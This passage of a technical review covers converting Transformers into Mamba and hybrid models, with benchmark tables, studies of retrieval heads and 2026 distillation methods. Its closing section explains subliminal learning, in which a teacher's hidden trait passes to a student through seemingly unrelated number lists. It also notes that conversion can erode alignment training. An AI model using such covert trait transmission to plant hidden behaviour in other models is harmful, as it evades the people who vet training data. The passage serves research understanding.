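| Llama-3.2-1B (teacher) | up to 9 trillion | 55.3% | 46.0% |
| Llamba-1B | 8 billion | 53.2% | 38.0% |
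| Llama-3.2-3B (teacher) | 9 trillion | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| Llamba-3B | 10 billion | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (teacher) | 15 trillion | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| Llamba-8B | 12 billion | 67.8% | 61.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B, from scratch | 7.3 trillion | 67.0% | 65.0% |

The paper reports an average of 68.8% for Llamba-8B, but the model's eight scores average 67.8%. Llamba-3B scores higher than its teacher, probably because all the students were trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter Llama in the last part of training. On MMLU, every student scores 7 to 8 points below its teacher.

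Wang and colleagues converted Llama 3 8B Instruct using 20 billion tokens. They kept some attention layers, so their results show how much the loss depends on those layers. The table gives their Mamba-2 versions' scores on MT-Bench (GPT-4's ratings of conversations from 1 to 10), average scores on ten general tests, and scores on GSM8K.

| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | Ten tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
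| All (teacher) | 8.00 | – | – |
| 50% | 7.32 | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| 25% | 6.74 | 60.6% | 38.1% |
| 12.5% | 6.48 | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| None | 5.64 | 54.7% | – |

The converted model with a quarter of its attention layers scored slightly higher than an NVIDIA hybrid trained from scratch on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which averaged 59.6% on the same ten tests. Keeping fewer attention layers reduced mathematics scores the most. Going from half the layers to a quarter lowered scores by 3 points on the general tests and by 21 on GSM8K.

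### Copying from a state of fixed size

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that any model with a state of fixed size has a limit on copying. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it can't repeat both correctly. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of length n, so copying every text of that length requires

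b ≥ n log₂ V

They proved that a two-layer Transformer, which has no such restriction, can copy texts exponentially long in its size. In their tests of pretrained models, Transformers were far better than state-space models at copying and at retrieving information from the prompt.

Converted models do badly even on short prompts, which the proof alone doesn't explain. Llamba-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head has a state of 128 × 64 numbers, for a total of more than 8 million. At 16 bits each, these numbers could in principle hold millions of tokens. Yet on SWDE, where a model has to extract details from a web page in its prompt, Llamba-8B scores 20.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scores 90.8%, because Llamba-8B's layers can't write and read individual items in the state precisely enough.

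The usual benchmarks largely fail to measure recall. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models of several designs from scratch and found that commonsense scores predicted recall only moderately well (correlation 0.70).

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced much of the loss to a few heads. They began with MMLU, a test in which the model answers each four-option question with a letter. As they removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, its scores on other knowledge tests fell gradually, but its MMLU score stayed about the same until they removed one particular layer, and then collapsed.

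Two heads were responsible. A gather head in layer 16 collects each answer option into the line break that follows it. An aggregate head in layer 17 attends from the end of the prompt to those line breaks and selects the right one. When the researchers kept only the model's first 18 layers, with a single head in each of the last two, it still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing the gather head lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 25.6%, while the average on the other knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

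Bick and colleagues go too far when they conclude that MMLU mainly measures retrieval, on the grounds that a model with little knowledge left can do well on it. A model has to know which option is right before it can find the letter, so the pruned model must have kept a good deal of knowledge. It may score low on the other tests because they use the probability of a whole answer, which the missing layers help to compute.

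Disabling a single head also caused the collapse only in the pruned model. The complete model has other heads that can perform retrieval, so the researchers disabled its most important retrieval heads in groups.

| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge tests | Llamba-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 27.3% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 21.7% | 67.1% | 59.6% |
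| 20 | 38.1% | 9.4% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 7.8% | 64.4% | 58.1% |

Disabling 20 heads out of about a thousand lowered Llama's MMLU score by 30 points and its scores on the knowledge tests by less than 4. Llamba's scores fell little, which suggests that it spreads retrieval over many weaker heads. But its heads follow the same two steps. The researchers pruned Llama, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba to their gather and aggregate heads in the last two layers. They then let the gather heads read only within each option and the aggregate heads read only the line breaks, and all three models did as well on MMLU as before.

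Aggregate heads focus less sharply in the state-space models, where they also pick up tokens next to the line breaks, much as the query in the two-key example picked up part of the wrong value. Hybrids avoid this problem by using attention for this step. When the researchers disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its average on the knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

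### Keeping ten heads out of 512

If a few attention heads do most of the retrieval, a conversion can keep those and replace the rest. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. They disabled each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up a value in an invented list. They kept the heads whose removal hurt retrieval most, replaced the others with Mamba-2 heads and trained the student on the teacher's outputs.

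| Heads kept | Knowledge tests, share of teacher's score | Retrieval-heavy tests, share of teacher's score | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 49% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 101% | 95% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 102% | 96% | 72.5% |
| 512 | 103% | 98% | 75.3% |

The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Keeping all 96 heads of layers 1, 6 and 11 recovered 82% of the teacher's retrieval score, while keeping just ten well-chosen heads recovered more. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten heads recovered 96%.

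Localization was useful here, unlike in the fact-editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, where it was little help in choosing which layer to edit. The tasks also differ, because an editor can override a fact by changing a layer other than the one that stores it, but a designer who removes the retrieval heads has to replace their function, which the Mamba heads perform badly.

With a recurrent state one-eighth the usual size, the converted model needs 11 megabytes for its attention memory and recurrent state at 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 for the original. But with this smaller state and 20 retained heads, the model recovered 90% of the teacher's retrieval score instead of 95%. The researchers tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

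### Conversions in 2026

Recent conversions of large models mostly keep some attention, although *Attention to Mamba* (2026) still proposes a recipe for converting Transformers into Mamba models. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced half of the attention layers in Qwen3-32B, one of the largest models converted so far. They copied the weights, aligned each new layer with the attention layer it replaced, and then trained the whole model on ordinary next-token prediction. This took less than 0.5% of the tokens used to pretrain the original.

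The converted hybrid model scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen3-32B on reasoning benchmarks because of its additional training. When Qwen3-32B received the same training, it scored within about 1% of the hybrid. The model therefore lost almost no reasoning ability in the conversion, which also halved the memory needed for context and made text generation up to 2.3 times as fast on long inputs.

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, replace more of the attention with much less training. Their method, OPAL, keeps 9 of 36 attention layers and converts the other 27 to Gated DeltaNet layers, which subtract what the state already returns for a key before writing a new value. In the two-key example, plain linear attention returns 26 for the second value, while this rule returns exactly 20 if nothing decays and the write is at full strength.

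Raje and colleagues found that earlier conversions fail at long reasoning because the student learns from fixed texts and is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. When it makes a mistake while writing an answer, the mistake also enters the recurrent state and affects every later token. Some students end up repeating themselves or producing unrelated text.

OPAL adds a stage in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Training minimizes

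Σ p_student(y) log [p_student(y) / p_teacher(y)]

at each position of the student's answer. The answers start at 512 tokens, and their maximum length doubles whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000. With 3 billion tokens in total, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B kept all of their retrieval ability at every length up to 32,000 tokens, and 83% and 93% of their mathematical reasoning. On the MATH-500 benchmark they scored 92% and 93.8%, compared with 96.4% and 97% for their teachers. The students averaged 67.6% and 72.2% over the mathematics tests, while the best earlier conversion managed 21.6%.

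A conversion can also weaken what a model learned after pretraining. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its converted models may follow instructions less well and lose some of their alignment training, because the conversion uses pretraining-style text. Anyone who converts a model therefore needs to retest its refusals and other safety behavior, as well as its benchmark performance.

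### Relearning a capability or moving a part

These results show that a new architecture can relearn a capability with the teacher's help, but not that anyone can find the capability in the teacher and move it to another network. The researchers copied whole MLPs without knowing which facts each one held, then trained the new layers on millions or billions of tokens until those layers gave the MLPs the kind of inputs they were trained on. OPAL's students regained their mathematical reasoning through practice, without anyone needing to know where the teacher carries it out.

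One experiment in the gather-and-aggregate study comes closer to moving a part between architectures. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba-8B by training each layer separately to match Llama-3.1-8B, without the final stage that trains the layers together. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with Llama's version, with no further training. Most replacements did nothing or made the model worse, but replacing layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Inserting only the aggregate head they had found in that layer raised it to 44%, and adding a second one raised it to 50%.

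So the located heads worked inside a network with a different architecture. But training had made every layer of that network reproduce Llama's activations, so the heads received nearly the same inputs as in Llama. A separately trained Mamba would represent the same text along unrelated axes, and the heads would need a map like those Zeng and colleagues fitted for their transplants between Qwen and Granite.

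### Subliminal learning

A student normally learns an ability from teacher outputs that display it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also learn a trait from outputs that appear unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, the teacher is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and may begin a reply with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in a Qwen model and a Gemma model.

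The trait passes to a student that shares the teacher's starting model, and mostly fails to pass to one that doesn't. The mathematics of a small training step suggests why. Suppose both start from the weights θ, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ + d. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs change by about Jd. A student that takes one step toward those outputs changes its own weights by a multiple of JᵀJd, and

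d·(JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. A different model has different derivatives, so matching the same numbers won't necessarily move it toward the trait.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its number output is w₁ + w₂, and its fondness for cats is w₁. The teacher's training raises w₁ by 2 and lowers w₂ by 1, which raises its number output by 1. A student with the same starting weights matches that output by raising both weights by 0.5, so its fondness for cats increases even though its training data contains nothing about cats. A second model whose number output was w₂ alone would match the teacher by changing only w₂. The example also shows why the transfer is unreliable, since the first student's w₂ rose while the teacher's fell.

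*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to training LoRA adapters instead of the full weights. If that is right, the effect depends on the training method as well as the starting weights.

Either way, the numbers carry a signal that affects only networks with particular weights. A worked mathematical solution instead spells out the reasoning, so any network able to learn the steps can learn from it. This is why conversion can transfer reasoning to new layers, while a teacher's hidden trait usually doesn't transfer to an unrelated model. A converted student is an intermediate case because it has the teacher's MLPs and embeddings but new layers between them, and how much of such a signal it would pick up is an open question.
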